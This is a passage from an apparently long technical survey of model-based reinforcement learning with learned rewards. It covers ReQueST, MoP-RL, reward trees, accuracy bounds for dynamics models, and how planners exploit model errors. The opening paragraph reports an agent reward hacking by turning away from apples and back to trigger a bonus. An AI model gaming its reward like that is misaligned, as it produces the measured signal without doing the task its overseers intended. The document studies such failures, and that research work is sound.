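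The agent found another way to produce the pattern. It sometimes approached an apple, turned sharply away so the apple left its view, then turned back and repeated the movement. This is reward hacking, and neither round of feedback could have corrected it, because the contractors' sketches did not determine the bonus. Rahtz and colleagues trace the problem to their reward model, which scores one image at a time. Eating an apple is visible only as a change between images, so the model would have needed some memory to recognise it.

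### Safety and performance

In the arena with the edge, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training R2D2, a model-free agent that received the true rewards. Even in the best case, R2D2 fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay away from the edge. All the falls in ReQueST's training happened while contractors were exploring. The researchers had not tried hard to prevent these falls, and suggest that paying people to be more careful could bring the number close to zero.

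Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure, including new sketches, without any trajectory that contained a fall. The resulting agent was about as safe as the original. The dynamics model had not been trained on any falls, but contractors gave −1 to clips in which the agent came close to the edge, which was enough to keep it away. Some dangers have no such margin, and they give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where safe and unsafe differ only in whether the grippers are closed. They suggest training the dynamics model on plastic cups and hoping that it generalises.

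The ReQueST agent was safer but performed worse than R2D2. It ate two of the three apples on average, while R2D2 ate all three and an agent that moved randomly ate one. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task in another version of the arena, where R2D2's reward depended on the distance between two movable blocks. R2D2 learned to push the blocks apart instead of collecting apples. ReQueST's reward came from the sketches, so moving the blocks didn't increase it.

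The agent did much worse with good, unsafe and neutral labels than with sketches, and barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so there were hardly any good examples to learn from, whereas a sketch rewards every step towards an apple. Performance levelled off at about 250 sketches, which suggests that much less labelling might have been enough.

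The result is less directly applicable to a physical robot because the researchers chose their reward model's settings by testing agents in the arena itself, which they acknowledge would not be possible in the real world. They did this because the model's error on held-out sketches predicted performance poorly.

### Comparisons from the planner's own search

ReQueST runs a separate search to find its queries. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, MoP-RL, that avoids this search by taking queries from the imagined trajectories its planner already generates. The planner uses CEM, which produces hundreds of these trajectories for every decision and normally discards them.

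At one random moment in each episode, MoP-RL saves some of these candidates from every CEM iteration. Those from the last iteration are among the best, while the search rejected those from earlier iterations. Candidates from the last iteration alone would be nearly identical, so a person would have to choose between two almost equal approaches to the cup. Including earlier iterations lets the person compare a clumsy approach with the one that r̂ currently favours, and immediately say if r̂ is wrong.

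MoP-RL then selects the pairs whose answers should be most informative, using an ensemble of reward models:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how uncertain a yes-or-no answer is, in bits. Suppose one reward model predicts that people prefer the first clip with probability 0.9 and another predicts 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both models predict 0.5, the average is the same but the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. Both models then rate the two clips about equally good, so a person's answer would add little information.

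People can also supply a few demonstrations at the start. MoP-RL trains a policy to imitate them and runs it in the dynamics model with different amounts of random noise. It assumes that rollouts with less noise are better, so it can generate comparisons without asking anyone or moving the robot.

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, the model-free method that reuses old transitions. All the preferences came from a program that made no errors and skipped any pair whose true returns were too close. The table shows results for MoP-RL without demonstrations.

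| Task and number of comparisons | Method | Exploration before feedback (trajectories) | Training rollouts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with coordinates, 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% success |
| Maze with images, 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% success |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% success |
| Scratching an itch, 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | average reward −46.1 |
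| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | average reward −26.9 |

Two demonstrations reduced the number of training rollouts in the simple maze from 30 to 18, and ten raised the success rate in the image maze from 25% to 69%. In the itch-scratching task, a simulated robot arm has to touch the right spot on a person's arm without pressing too hard. The result for this task is averaged over only four test rollouts.

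The image maze provides a weak comparison with PEBBLE, because PEBBLE's designers had tested it only on low-dimensional rewards and Liu and colleagues had to adapt it themselves. Liu and colleagues also taught the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip after collecting 5,000 trajectories for the dynamics model. They show one successful flip but do not compare the result with another method.

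### How many users pay for the dynamics model

In the simple maze, learning one user's preferences takes 1,030 trajectories with MoP-RL and 350 with PEBBLE. The MoP-RL total includes 1,000 trajectories used to train its dynamics model beforehand. Without those, MoP-RL needs less than a sixth of PEBBLE's interaction.

Liu and colleagues argue that several users can share the cost, because the dynamics are the same for all of them. PEBBLE's exploration doesn't depend on the reward either, so a fair count reuses both sets. For n users, the totals are equal when

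1,000 + 30n = 150 + 200n

850 = 170n

n = 5

At that point, both methods have used 1,150 trajectories. With ten users, MoP-RL needs 1,300 trajectories and PEBBLE needs 2,150. The same calculation applies to one user whose reward changes completely ten times.

The figure of five depends on which rollout counts the experiment tested. PEBBLE succeeded in 81% of attempts after 100 rollouts and in all of them after 200, but the experiment tested no number in between. If 150 rollouts would have been enough for PEBBLE, MoP-RL would need fewer trajectories only from the eighth user. MoP-RL might also have worked with a smaller dynamics dataset, which would lower the number of users needed.

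In the itch-scratching task, training for n users takes 2,500 + 8n trajectories with MoP-RL and 150 + 100n with PEBBLE. MoP-RL uses less interaction from the 26th user onwards, with 2,708 trajectories against 2,750. MoP-RL's reward was also better, so PEBBLE might have needed more than 100 rollouts per user to match it, and MoP-RL could need fewer than 26 users to use less interaction.

Some trajectories are harder to collect than others, however. A team may be able to gather exploration data for the dynamics model overnight in a padded test area, while the training rollouts take place with a user present. In that case, reducing the rollouts per user from 200 to 30 may be worthwhile even if there is only one user.

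### Reward trees for aircraft handling

A dynamics model can also be worth training even for a single reward. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) wanted to capture how expert pilots judge the handling of a fast jet. They used three simulated tasks: following another aircraft in formation, chasing one that turns unpredictably, and approaching a runway. The labelled clips were episodes the agent had flown in the simulator, not imagined ones, so the dynamics model sped up only the optimisation.

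The researchers chose a model-based agent, PETS, because the dynamics stay the same while the reward is still changing. The agent then has less to relearn after each reward update and is less likely to settle on a poor policy too early. On the formation task, PETS needed 200 episodes, while the model-free algorithm SAC needed about 50,000 to do as well. On one GPU, this took 25–60 minutes with PETS and 9 hours with SAC. With SAC, a person giving the feedback would have had to stay for the 9 hours, mostly waiting for the next few pairs.

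The 200 episodes apparently exclude the data used to train the dynamics model. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) describe training it on 100,000 random transitions, equivalent to 5,000 episodes of 20 steps. With those included, PETS used 5,200 episodes, about a tenth of SAC's total. The reduction would probably be smaller compared with a more data-efficient model-free method such as PEBBLE.

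The studies mainly examine the form of the reward model. A neural network gives a score without showing how it was calculated. A *reward tree* instead assigns rewards through a series of yes-or-no questions about measurable features, such as whether the altitude is below 50. Each path ends in a leaf, and every state in that leaf gets the same reward.

To calculate the rewards, the algorithm first estimates a return for each trajectory from the comparisons. It then divides each return by the trajectory's length and averages the results over all the time steps in a leaf. If a leaf contains three steps from a trajectory worth 0.8 per step and one from a trajectory worth 0.4, its reward is (3 × 0.8 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.7. The algorithm grows the tree by adding the question that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, and later removes questions that contribute little.

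Both kinds of reward model learned from 1,000 error-free synthetic comparisons of 200 trajectories. The table gives the median performance loss over ten runs, where 0 matches planning with the true reward and 1 matches acting randomly.

| Task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Formation | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Landing | 0.014 | 0.050 |

The trees did slightly worse on every task. The gap was largest for formation flying, where the true reward is a simple sum of three terms, perhaps because a tree can only approximate a slope with steps. For both kinds of model, performance fell significantly only when more than about 20% of the labels were wrong.

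The advantage of a tree of about 20 leaves is that people can read it. The best tree for the chase task had correctly learned that flying below an altitude of 50 is bad, and the agent using it flew that low in only 8 of 500 flights. But the tree had not learned that the ideal distance to the other aircraft is 20, because none of the questions it learned from used a distance below 43. Bewley and colleagues also found a leaf with a suspiciously high reward and traced it to a single time step of one trajectory. An engineer could correct such an error before a planner exploits it, which is much harder with a neural network. Bewley and colleagues leave a study with real experts to future work, so it is unknown whether a tree this small can represent real pilots' preferences.

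### Queries from recorded data alone

In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) consider the case where a team has only old recordings and cannot make new ones. Their algorithm, Sim-OPRL, trains a dynamics model on the recordings and collects preferences between rollouts that the model generates.

Sim-OPRL is pessimistic about uncertain dynamics, which discourages rollouts that go beyond the recordings. It is optimistic about uncertain rewards, so it favours comparisons that might reveal a better policy. For the arm, this would mean asking about two ways of reaching the handle that the recordings cover well but that people have not yet compared, rather than about a collision that the model cannot predict reliably. According to the paper's theoretical guarantee, the number of samples that Sim-OPRL needs depends on how well the recordings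 cover the best policy. Asking people more questions cannot make up for having no recording that comes close to a good movement.

### Judging behaviour that cannot happen

Any imagined query can contain an error from the dynamics model, but sometimes this does no harm. In ReQueST's queries for the navigation task, the agent jumped from the starting corner to any point on the map in a single step, although it would have needed at least 142 steps to cross the square. The labels were still correct because they depended only on where the agent ended up. If the reward had depended on speed or route, the same queries would have been misleading.

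People may not be able to tell what an imagined video shows. In Rahtz and colleagues' clips, apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. The researchers told contractors to give 0 to anything too blurry to recognise and to ignore apples that were only partly visible. Such rules make labels consistent, but they also affect which plans the planner chooses. A clear image of the edge gets −1 and a blurred one gets 0, so a plan can look safer because the dynamics model has failed to predict where it leads. Similarly, an apple that vanishes through a prediction error could trigger the 100-point bonus as if the agent had eaten it.

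A clear and convincing clip can be a greater problem when the motion it shows is physically impossible. Suppose that in one clip the gripper passes through the rim of the cup and reaches the handle in half a second, while in the other it goes round the cup and takes a full second. The person doesn't notice the contact and prefers the faster movement. On the real arm, that movement would knock the cup over, and the person would reject it.

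The effect on the reward model depends on its inputs. If r̂ takes as input only the distance to the handle and whether the cup is upright, it correctly learns that reaching the handle quickly with the cup upright is good. Only the dynamics model is then wrong, and recordings of real collisions can correct it. If r̂ also takes the gripper's path as input, it may learn that passing very close to the rim is good. It can keep that preference after the team has corrected the dynamics model, and the team then needs new comparisons to remove it.

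A person who notices the error can also mislead the reward model. If they reject the faster clip because it is impossible, r̂ is trained only on their preference for the slower one and may learn to penalise speed. People therefore need a way to report that a clip is impossible without expressing a preference. Christiano and colleagues let contractors say that they could not compare two clips, and discarded those pairs. This keeps the pairs from misleading r̂ but loses the information they contain about the dynamics model. A method called RENEW asks people to judge realism directly.

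Short clips that start from real states leave less time for errors to build up, but they cannot show later consequences. In Rahtz and colleagues' experiment, contractors judged clips of 50 steps, while the planner added up rewards over 100. The second half of every plan therefore relied on predictions further ahead than any the contractors had seen. Of the experiments with ReQueST, MoP-RL and reward trees, theirs is the only one in which people gave the feedback. In the others, programs computed the labels from predicted or simulated states, so those experiments could not show how often a person overlooks an impossible movement.

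## How accurate the dynamics model must be

A learned dynamics model is never exact, so a team has to know how much error its planner can tolerate. That depends on how far ahead the planner looks, how much return the team is willing to lose, and which predictions are wrong.

### The simulation lemma

The standard result, the *simulation lemma* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), bounds the difference between a policy's value in the environment and its value in the model. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no policy is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward. Let δ be the *total variation distance*, the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If a nudge tips the cup with probability 0.15 and the model predicts 0.12, δ for that nudge is 0.03.

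Let D be the largest gap between a policy's true and predicted values, over all starting states. Three errors contribute to it:

- The reward for the current step is wrong by at most ε_R.
- The model sends a share δ of the probability to the wrong states. At worst, it confuses a state worth 1/(1 − γ) with a state worth nothing, which adds γδ/(1 − γ).
- From the next state onwards, the values can still differ by D, which discounting reduces to γD.

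Together these give

D ≤ ε_R + γδ/(1 − γ) + γD

and solving for D gives

D ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γδ/(1 − γ)²

The reward error is multiplied by the effective horizon, because it can recur at every step. The dynamics error is multiplied by roughly the square of the horizon, because it can also recur at every step and each time affect all the rewards that follow. With γ = 0.99 and a dynamics error δ of 0.001, the predicted value can be wrong by 9.9 points out of a possible 100.

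With a δ of 0.02, the formula allows an error of 198 points, although the true error cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the recursion, which lets the model misplace a fresh share δ of the whole probability at every step. After 200 steps with a δ of 0.01, it would have misplaced 200% of the probability. But a rollout that has already gone wrong can't go wrong again. Lobel and Parr therefore track the share of probability that the environment and the model still have in common, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. After 200 steps, that is still 13%. Their bound is

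D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99 and a perfect reward model. The largest possible value is 100.

| Dynamics error δ | Original lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The new bound improves on the earlier one most when the model is poor. The two bounds nearly agree for an accurate model, so the square of the horizon remains a good guide in the range where planning is useful.

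Some environments reach this bound exactly, so it can't be improved without knowing more about the environment. Suppose the arm earns 1 point for every step in which it holds the cup. Its real grip never fails, but the model predicts that the cup slips with probability 0.01 at each step and that the arm can't pick it up again. Holding the cup is then worth 100 points in reality and about 50 in the model. Lobel and Parr note that the error acts like lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − δ).

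### Why the loss can be twice the error

The lemma compares one policy in two settings, but a planner chooses between policies. Let π* be the best policy in the environment and π̂ the best one in the model. The model rates π̂ at least as highly as π*, so the planner's loss comes only from misjudging the two:

loss ≤ (amount by which the model underrates π*) + (amount by which it overrates π̂)

If the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most D, the policy with the highest estimate is at most 2D worse than the best policy. Suppose a careful approach to the cup is worth 60 points and a quick one 41, and the model can be off by up to 10. It might predict 50 for the careful approach and 51 for the quick one. The planner would then pick the quick one and lose 19 points, close to the maximum of 20. The loss can exceed 2D if the planner fails to find the policy with the highest estimate.

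### Separate coefficients for the two models

Total variation distance is a poor measure of model error for the robot arm. If a push moves the cup exactly 20 mm and the model predicts 21 mm, the model puts all of its probability on the wrong outcome, so δ is 1. A prediction of 200 mm would also give a δ of 1.

Timor and colleagues instead measure the distance between the predicted and actual next states. A 2018 bound by Asadi, Misra and Littman assumed access to the true reward, and Timor and colleagues extend it by adding a term for the reward model's error. They also assume that the dynamics, the reward and the policy have *Lipschitz constants* L_f, L_r and L_π, which limit how much each one's output changes per unit of change in its input.

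Suppose the imagined state is a distance d from the real one. The policy reacts to the wrong state, so its action is wrong by up to L_π d. The next state is then wrong by up to c·d plus the new dynamics error ε_dyn, where c = L_f(1 + L_π). After t steps the distance is at most

ε_dyn (1 + c + c² + … + cᵗ⁻¹)

The reward turns this distance into points at a rate of up to L_r(1 + L_π). Adding up the discounted differences gives

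|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew/(1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γc)] × ε_dyn

where J is the policy's true return and Ĵ the return that the two learned models predict. The table shows the coefficients for L_r = 1 and L_π = 1.

| Coefficient of | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward error | 10 | 100 |
| Dynamics error, L_f = 0.5 | 180 | 19,800 |
| Dynamics error, L_f = 0.4 | 64 | 952 |

With L_f = 0.5, c is 1, so old errors stay the same size and new ones add to them. Making the effective horizon ten times longer then multiplies the dynamics coefficient by 110. With L_f = 0.4, c is 0.8 and old errors fade, so the coefficient grows only 15-fold. The coefficient therefore grows with roughly the square of the horizon only in systems where errors persist.

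The two coefficients can't be compared directly, because one multiplies an error in points and the other an error in distance. Measuring distances in metres instead of millimetres, with the reward in the same points, would make L_r 1,000 times larger.

### Where the formula stops applying

The sum is finite only if old errors grow more slowly than discounting shrinks them:

γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1

This is the *contraction condition*, and a real arm will usually violate it. If two cups stand 10 mm apart and nothing touches them, they are still 10 mm apart one step later, so L_f is at least 1. With γ = 0.99, L_π must then be below about 0.01, which means the policy can barely react to what it observes. Contact makes L_f larger still. If moving the gripper by 1 mm decides whether the cup tips over, L_f is enormous near the rim, and the formula uses the largest value anywhere.

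The condition is also pessimistic about the effect of feedback, because its derivation uses the size of the controller's reaction and ignores the direction. A good controller moves the gripper right when it is too far left, which reduces the error, but the derivation treats every reaction as if it increased the error. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when the condition does not hold.

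In a latent-state model, an encoder that makes the dynamics and reward vary more smoothly lowers the coefficient of the dynamics error in the bound. A training loss that penalises changes in direction between successive latent steps can encourage this smoothness. But a smoother latent state may also be harder to predict, and the bound improves only if the coefficient falls by a larger factor than the error rises.

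The bound held in all 525 tests, each of which combined an environment, a policy and a pair of deliberately perturbed models. Of these, 150 were synthetic and 375 were linear–quadratic–Gaussian problems, a textbook class with linear dynamics and a quadratic reward. In the median case, the bound was about 65 times the actual gap. The median factor was 29 for the textbook problems and 286 for the synthetic ones, but in a few cases the gap reached more than 99.9% of the bound. A team therefore can't estimate the gap by dividing the bound by 65, because it doesn't know in advance how loose the bound is for its own problem.

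### Splitting a budget between transitions and labels

Separate coefficients make it possible to ask where the next pound should go. Timor and colleagues assume that each error falls as a power of the number of samples:

ε_dyn = A_d · N_dyn^(−α) and ε_rew = A_r · N_rew^(−β)

The best split of a fixed budget is the one at which a little more money reduces the bound by the same amount wherever it goes. Their condition for this can be written in terms of spending:

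spending on transitions / spending on reward labels = (α × dynamics term) / (β × reward term)

The dynamics model and the reward model each contribute a term to the bound, equal to the model's error times its coefficient. If the dynamics term is 6, the reward term is 2, and both errors fall at the same rate, the team should spend three times as much on transitions as on labels. The terms change as the data grow, so the team can use this rule to check an existing split, but not to find the right one in a single calculation.

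The exponents can reverse the answer. In one experiment, Timor and colleagues fitted α = 0.11 for the dynamics and β = 0.96 for the reward. Halving the dynamics error would then take about 545 times as many transitions, while halving the reward error would take only about twice as many labels. With error terms of 6 for the dynamics and 2 for the reward, spending on transitions should be about a third of spending on labels under the rule. Although the dynamics cause more of the error, labels get more of the budget because extra transitions hardly improve the dynamics model.

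These exponents are not a reliable guide for a real project. The "environment" was a pair of small neural networks with random, fixed weights, and two more networks learned to imitate them from 2,000 to 200,000 samples. The dynamics network had to predict 12 numbers and the reward network only one. The true dynamics also ended in a function that squeezes each output between −1 and 1. The network learning them had no such function, which may explain some of its slow progress. The reward samples were exact numbers, not human comparisons. The experiment measured the average squared error, while the theory uses the worst error. Fitting the same curves to 30 linear–quadratic–Gaussian problems gave values close to 1 for both exponents.

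The Lipschitz constants are no more usable, since with them the rule overestimated the best ratio of transitions to labels by a median factor of about 1,968 on those 30 problems. When the researchers replaced them with measurements of how sensitive the policy's value was to each model's error, the predicted ratio was typically within about 6% on small nonlinear examples. This requires evaluating the policy in slightly altered models, which they say may be impractical at scale. A cruder test is to retrain once with half the transitions and once with half the labels, and see which lowers the final performance more.

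The general trends are more dependable. The best number of labels per transition rises when labels are cheaper or the horizon is shorter. A shorter horizon raises it because a dynamics error then affects fewer later rewards.

### Noisy labels and biased labels

Timor and colleagues also ask whether to buy many cheap reward labels or fewer accurate ones. They consider a basic policy-gradient algorithm that scores each rollout with noisy rewards. If the noise averages zero and is independent from step to step, the algorithm still moves the policy in the right direction on average. The noise only makes the updates more erratic, and this effect shrinks in proportion to the number of rollouts.

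For a fixed budget, the best label is the one with the lowest

price × variance of the noise

Suppose one person's score costs 1 unit and has a variance of 4. Averaging three people's scores costs 3 units and has a variance of 4/3, so the product of cost and variance is still 4 and averaging gains nothing. A slower, more careful score that costs 2 units and has a variance of 1 is better value, because its product is 2. If part of the variance remains however much the team pays, and the rest is inversely proportional to the price, the cheapest labels are best.

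A bias does not average out. If people consistently give too much credit for hovering near the cup, more rollouts only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong direction. This limits how far the result applies to a learned r̂, because a trained reward model has the same error every time the arm reaches a given state. That error acts as a bias even if the model's training labels were only noisy.

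### Accuracy as a preserved ranking

A planner doesn't need correct values if it can still tell which behaviour is better. A model that overrates every plan by 30 points leads to the same choice as a perfect one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its definition on this. A model T̂ is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) in the environment, but J(π′) > J(π) in the model

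The careful and quick approaches above are such a pair. The definition depends on the task, because a new reward can create or remove inversions even if the model stays the same.

The paper proves that inversions, pairs of policies whose order by value in the model is the reverse of their order in the environment, are essentially unavoidable. For any policy, one small change in its action probabilities raises its value fastest in the environment, and another raises it fastest in the model. If these two changes are drawn as arrows 10 degrees apart, some change lies at 85 degrees to one arrow and 95 degrees to the other, so it raises the value in one setting and lowers it in the other. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that form an inversion. Inversions are absent only if the arrows point the same way at every policy, and the paper shows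 that the two rankings are then identical.

The theorem assumes that the policy set contains some policy and every small adjustment to its probabilities. It still applies if the planner is restricted to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state. It is not yet known which conditions rule out inversions for a finite list of policies.

The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee, which is a much weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't determine how large the inversions are. The two policies in an inversion may differ by a thousandth of a point, and the optimiser may never compare them. The theorem also doesn't imply that the best policy in the model is bad.

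The paper also shows that for every inversion caused by a wrong dynamics model, some wrong reward in the true environment would invert the same pair. Seeing the planner prefer the worse of two behaviours is therefore not enough to tell whether the dynamics model or the learned reward is wrong. The reverse does not always hold, because when the reward depends only on the action and the policies ignore the state, a wrong reward can invert the ranking but wrong dynamics cannot.

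### The safe horizon

A more useful definition ignores small inversions. A model is *ε-exploitable* if the environment prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. For this to happen, the model must misjudge at least one of the two policies by more than ε. The bound by Lobel and Parr therefore gives the longest effective horizon at which it cannot happen:

H = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

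Rewards again lie between 0 and 1, so ε = 1 is the reward for one perfect step. The formula then becomes H = 1 + 1/√δ. A δ of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, but the arm's horizon of 100 steps needs a δ of about 0.0001. If the team accepts inversions of up to 10 points, a tenth of the maximum return, a δ of 0.0011 is enough.

The accuracy requirement loosens quickly as the horizon shortens. Cutting the horizon from 100 steps to 50 allows about four times as much error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes that this agrees with a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues, who recommend planning over a shorter effective horizon when data are scarce. However, a shorter horizon also makes the planner give less weight to later outcomes.

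The formula is exact for the worst environment, in which the model swaps a safe action with one that can lead to a permanent failure. In other environments, the largest inversions are much smaller than the formula allows. In the paper's examples, which have three states and an effective horizon of 10, one model with a δ of 0.81 had inversions of at most 0.66 points, while the guarantee only ruled out those above 8.79. Another model was more accurate, with a δ of 0.64, but less safe to plan with, because it had inversions of up to 4.35 points.

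Nobody could verify such a δ on a real arm, because estimating a tipping probability of 0.15 to within 0.0001 takes about 13 million nudges for just one action in one state. The theory also covers only finite numbers of states and actions.

### What to measure

Practical tests use a finite sample of situations. There are four common measures, and each can miss something that matters to the planner.

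| Measure | Compares | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One-step error | Predicted and recorded next states, always starting from a real state | How errors grow over a rollout |
| Multi-step error | Predicted and real trajectories under the same actions | Whether the errors affect the reward |
| Value error | Predicted and actual returns | Whether the errors change the planner's choice |
| Rank agreement | The order of several plans by predicted and by actual return | How much a wrong choice costs |

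Suppose a team tries four plans for reaching the cup and scores the real and imagined trajectories with the same r̂.

| Plan | Actual return | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the side, slowly | 6.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| From the side, quickly | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| From the front | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Across the rim | 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Model B has half the average value error of model A (1.5 against 3.0), but planning with model B selects the worst plan and loses 5 points, while planning with model A selects the best.

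Researchers usually report rank agreement as Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Model B's correlation is −0.2, which clearly indicates a poor ranking. In a longer list, the correlation can be high even when the model leads the planner to a bad choice. If a model orders 50 plans correctly except that it puts the worst one first, the correlation is still 0.88, yet the planner picks the worst plan. The most direct measure is therefore the *regret*, the actual return of the best plan minus that of the plan the planner picks using the model.

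### Does prediction loss track control?

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) used the models and planner of PETS to test whether dynamics models that predict better also lead to better control, as most researchers then assumed. They trained 1,000 models of cartpole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah. They compared each model's one-step likelihood with the reward the planner earned using it. Higher likelihood on data from expert trajectories tended to go with higher reward, but likelihood on data from the whole state space showed no clear trend with reward.

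They also took a cartpole model that gave a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make control worse without making the likelihood worse. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that a model with a good likelihood can still control poorly, but not that such failures are common, because ordinary training does not search for them.

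As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to transitions close to an expert trajectory. This helped when data were scarce. But models trained only on points very near the expert trajectory controlled the cart worse, because the planner's noisy actions took it into states outside their training data. The method also requires knowing a near-optimal trajectory in advance. Each time people revise the reward, that trajectory changes and the weights must be updated.

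Their findings have held up in part. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) still describes predictive accuracy as often uncorrelated with the quality of the chosen actions. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence, from an experiment that controlled where the errors occurred. The agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8 by 8 grid. Six of the 12 state variables matter for this task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, while the other six, such as a moving distractor, do not.

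Across 55 models, planning success had a correlation of −0.84 with prediction error in the relevant variables, but only −0.25 with total prediction error. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% succeeded in 97% and 37% of attempts. Small errors in the relevant variables did not reduce success as long as the predicted position stayed in the right cell, but success fell sharply once errors moved it out of that cell.

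The result follows partly from the design, because the planner ignored the irrelevant variables, so errors in them could not affect its choices. The researchers also knew which variables mattered. When they tried to estimate this from a learned model, as a real project would have to, the measure did not work well. For a team with a changing reward, the most important finding may be that the ranking of models can reverse when the task changes. In one variant, a previously irrelevant colour determined which of two goals was safe, so errors in predicting it now mattered.

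Other evidence gives more support to using prediction error to judge a model. *ε-WM* (2026) compares eleven models with the same planner on a control task with failing joints. Models with lower multi-step error tended to have higher returns, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and return. The most accurate model also had the highest return.

The planning horizon may explain some of the disagreement. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of a latent world model called LeWorldModel, tests three saved versions whose one-step errors span a sevenfold range. Versions with lower error planned better when the goal was near, but the two most accurate did worse than random actions when it was far away. Choosing the version with the lowest one-step error would have meant choosing the worst of the three for distant goals, though three versions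 are too few to establish a general pattern.

Prediction error seems most informative when it covers several steps and the models being compared share a task and a planner. It is a reasonable way to discard bad models during training, but a poor way to choose between good ones or to decide that a model is ready for a new reward.

A model can also achieve a low error when its predictions barely depend on the actions, for example if most of the scene stays still. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) includes two checks for this. The first hides or shuffles the actions and measures how much the prediction error rises. The second runs several action sequences from the same starting state and compares how the predicted and real outcomes change. The second check is closer to how a planner uses the model, because a planner always compares different actions from one state.

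With a learned reward, the same mismatch occurs twice, once in the dynamics model and once in the reward model. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, apply the idea to the reward models used to train language models. These reward models are often only 60–75% accurate on held-out comparisons. Lambert and Calandra argue that neither this accuracy nor a rising reward during training ensures that people will prefer the resulting language model. For the arm, none of the four measures in the table above tests whether r̂ is right. One-step and multi-step error do not involve r̂, while value error and rank agreement use it to score both the real and the imagined trajectories.

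### Setting a target

The worst-case bounds are far too strict to use as specifications, so the accuracy target has to come from the task. A team that waited for a δ of 0.0001 would never run its planner, yet the agents described earlier plan successfully with models that nobody has shown to be nearly that accurate. The bounds still help a designer decide what to change, because they show that the horizon matters more than anything else that is easy to adjust.

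**Choosing a tolerance.** Under the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 1 point in r̂ between two clips, before any rescaling, means that people prefer the better one 73% of the time. A difference of 0.4 points means they prefer it 60% of the time. People would therefore often not notice a loss of 0.4 points, and a much smaller tolerance would be more precise than the labels. Safety needs a separate limit, such as no contact with the rim.

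**Some steps matter more than others.** Suppose the planned path passes the rim with 10 mm to spare after 20 steps. If errors simply add up, the model can be wrong by 0.5 mm per step. If existing errors also grow by 10% per step, the limit is about 0.17 mm. With MPC, the arm observes its position before every decision. If it can still swerve five steps before the rim, only the error over those five steps has to stay below 10 mm, which allows 2 mm per step if errors simply add up. This assumes that the earlier steps have not already committed the arm to a bad route.

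The quantities that matter include everything r̂ takes as input and everything that later affects those inputs. If r̂ depends on whether the cup is upright, the gripper's position near the rim matters even if it isn't an input to r̂.

The team tests the model on a sample of the planner's own plans, including some that the model rates as poor, and records the value error and the regret. If none of 30 plans exceeds the tolerance, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. If none of 300 does, the upper limit is about 1%. At five seconds per plan, 300 plans take the arm 25 minutes, plus the time to reset the cup. The team needs a simulator or a plastic cup for plans that might cause damage.

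The team has to repeat this test whenever r̂ changes. If the model fails the test, shortening the horizon is the quickest fix, but collecting new transitions from the failed plans is a more lasting one.

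## How planners exploit errors in the models

A planner picks the plans with the highest predicted return, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because the models overrate it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that in a large set of policies, some misranking is almost impossible to avoid. How much harm this does depends on which errors the planner can find and how hard it searches.

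### Selecting the most overrated plan

Suppose 1,000 plans have the same true return, and the models' scores for them have independent errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the models overrate the top-scoring plan by about 3.2 points. The average is 1.5 points with ten plans and 4.9 with a million. Searching more plans therefore increases the error of the chosen plan, even though the models have not changed.

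Real plans also differ in quality. If the true returns and the errors are independent and both follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ_T and σ_E, the chosen plan's expected advantage over the average plan is

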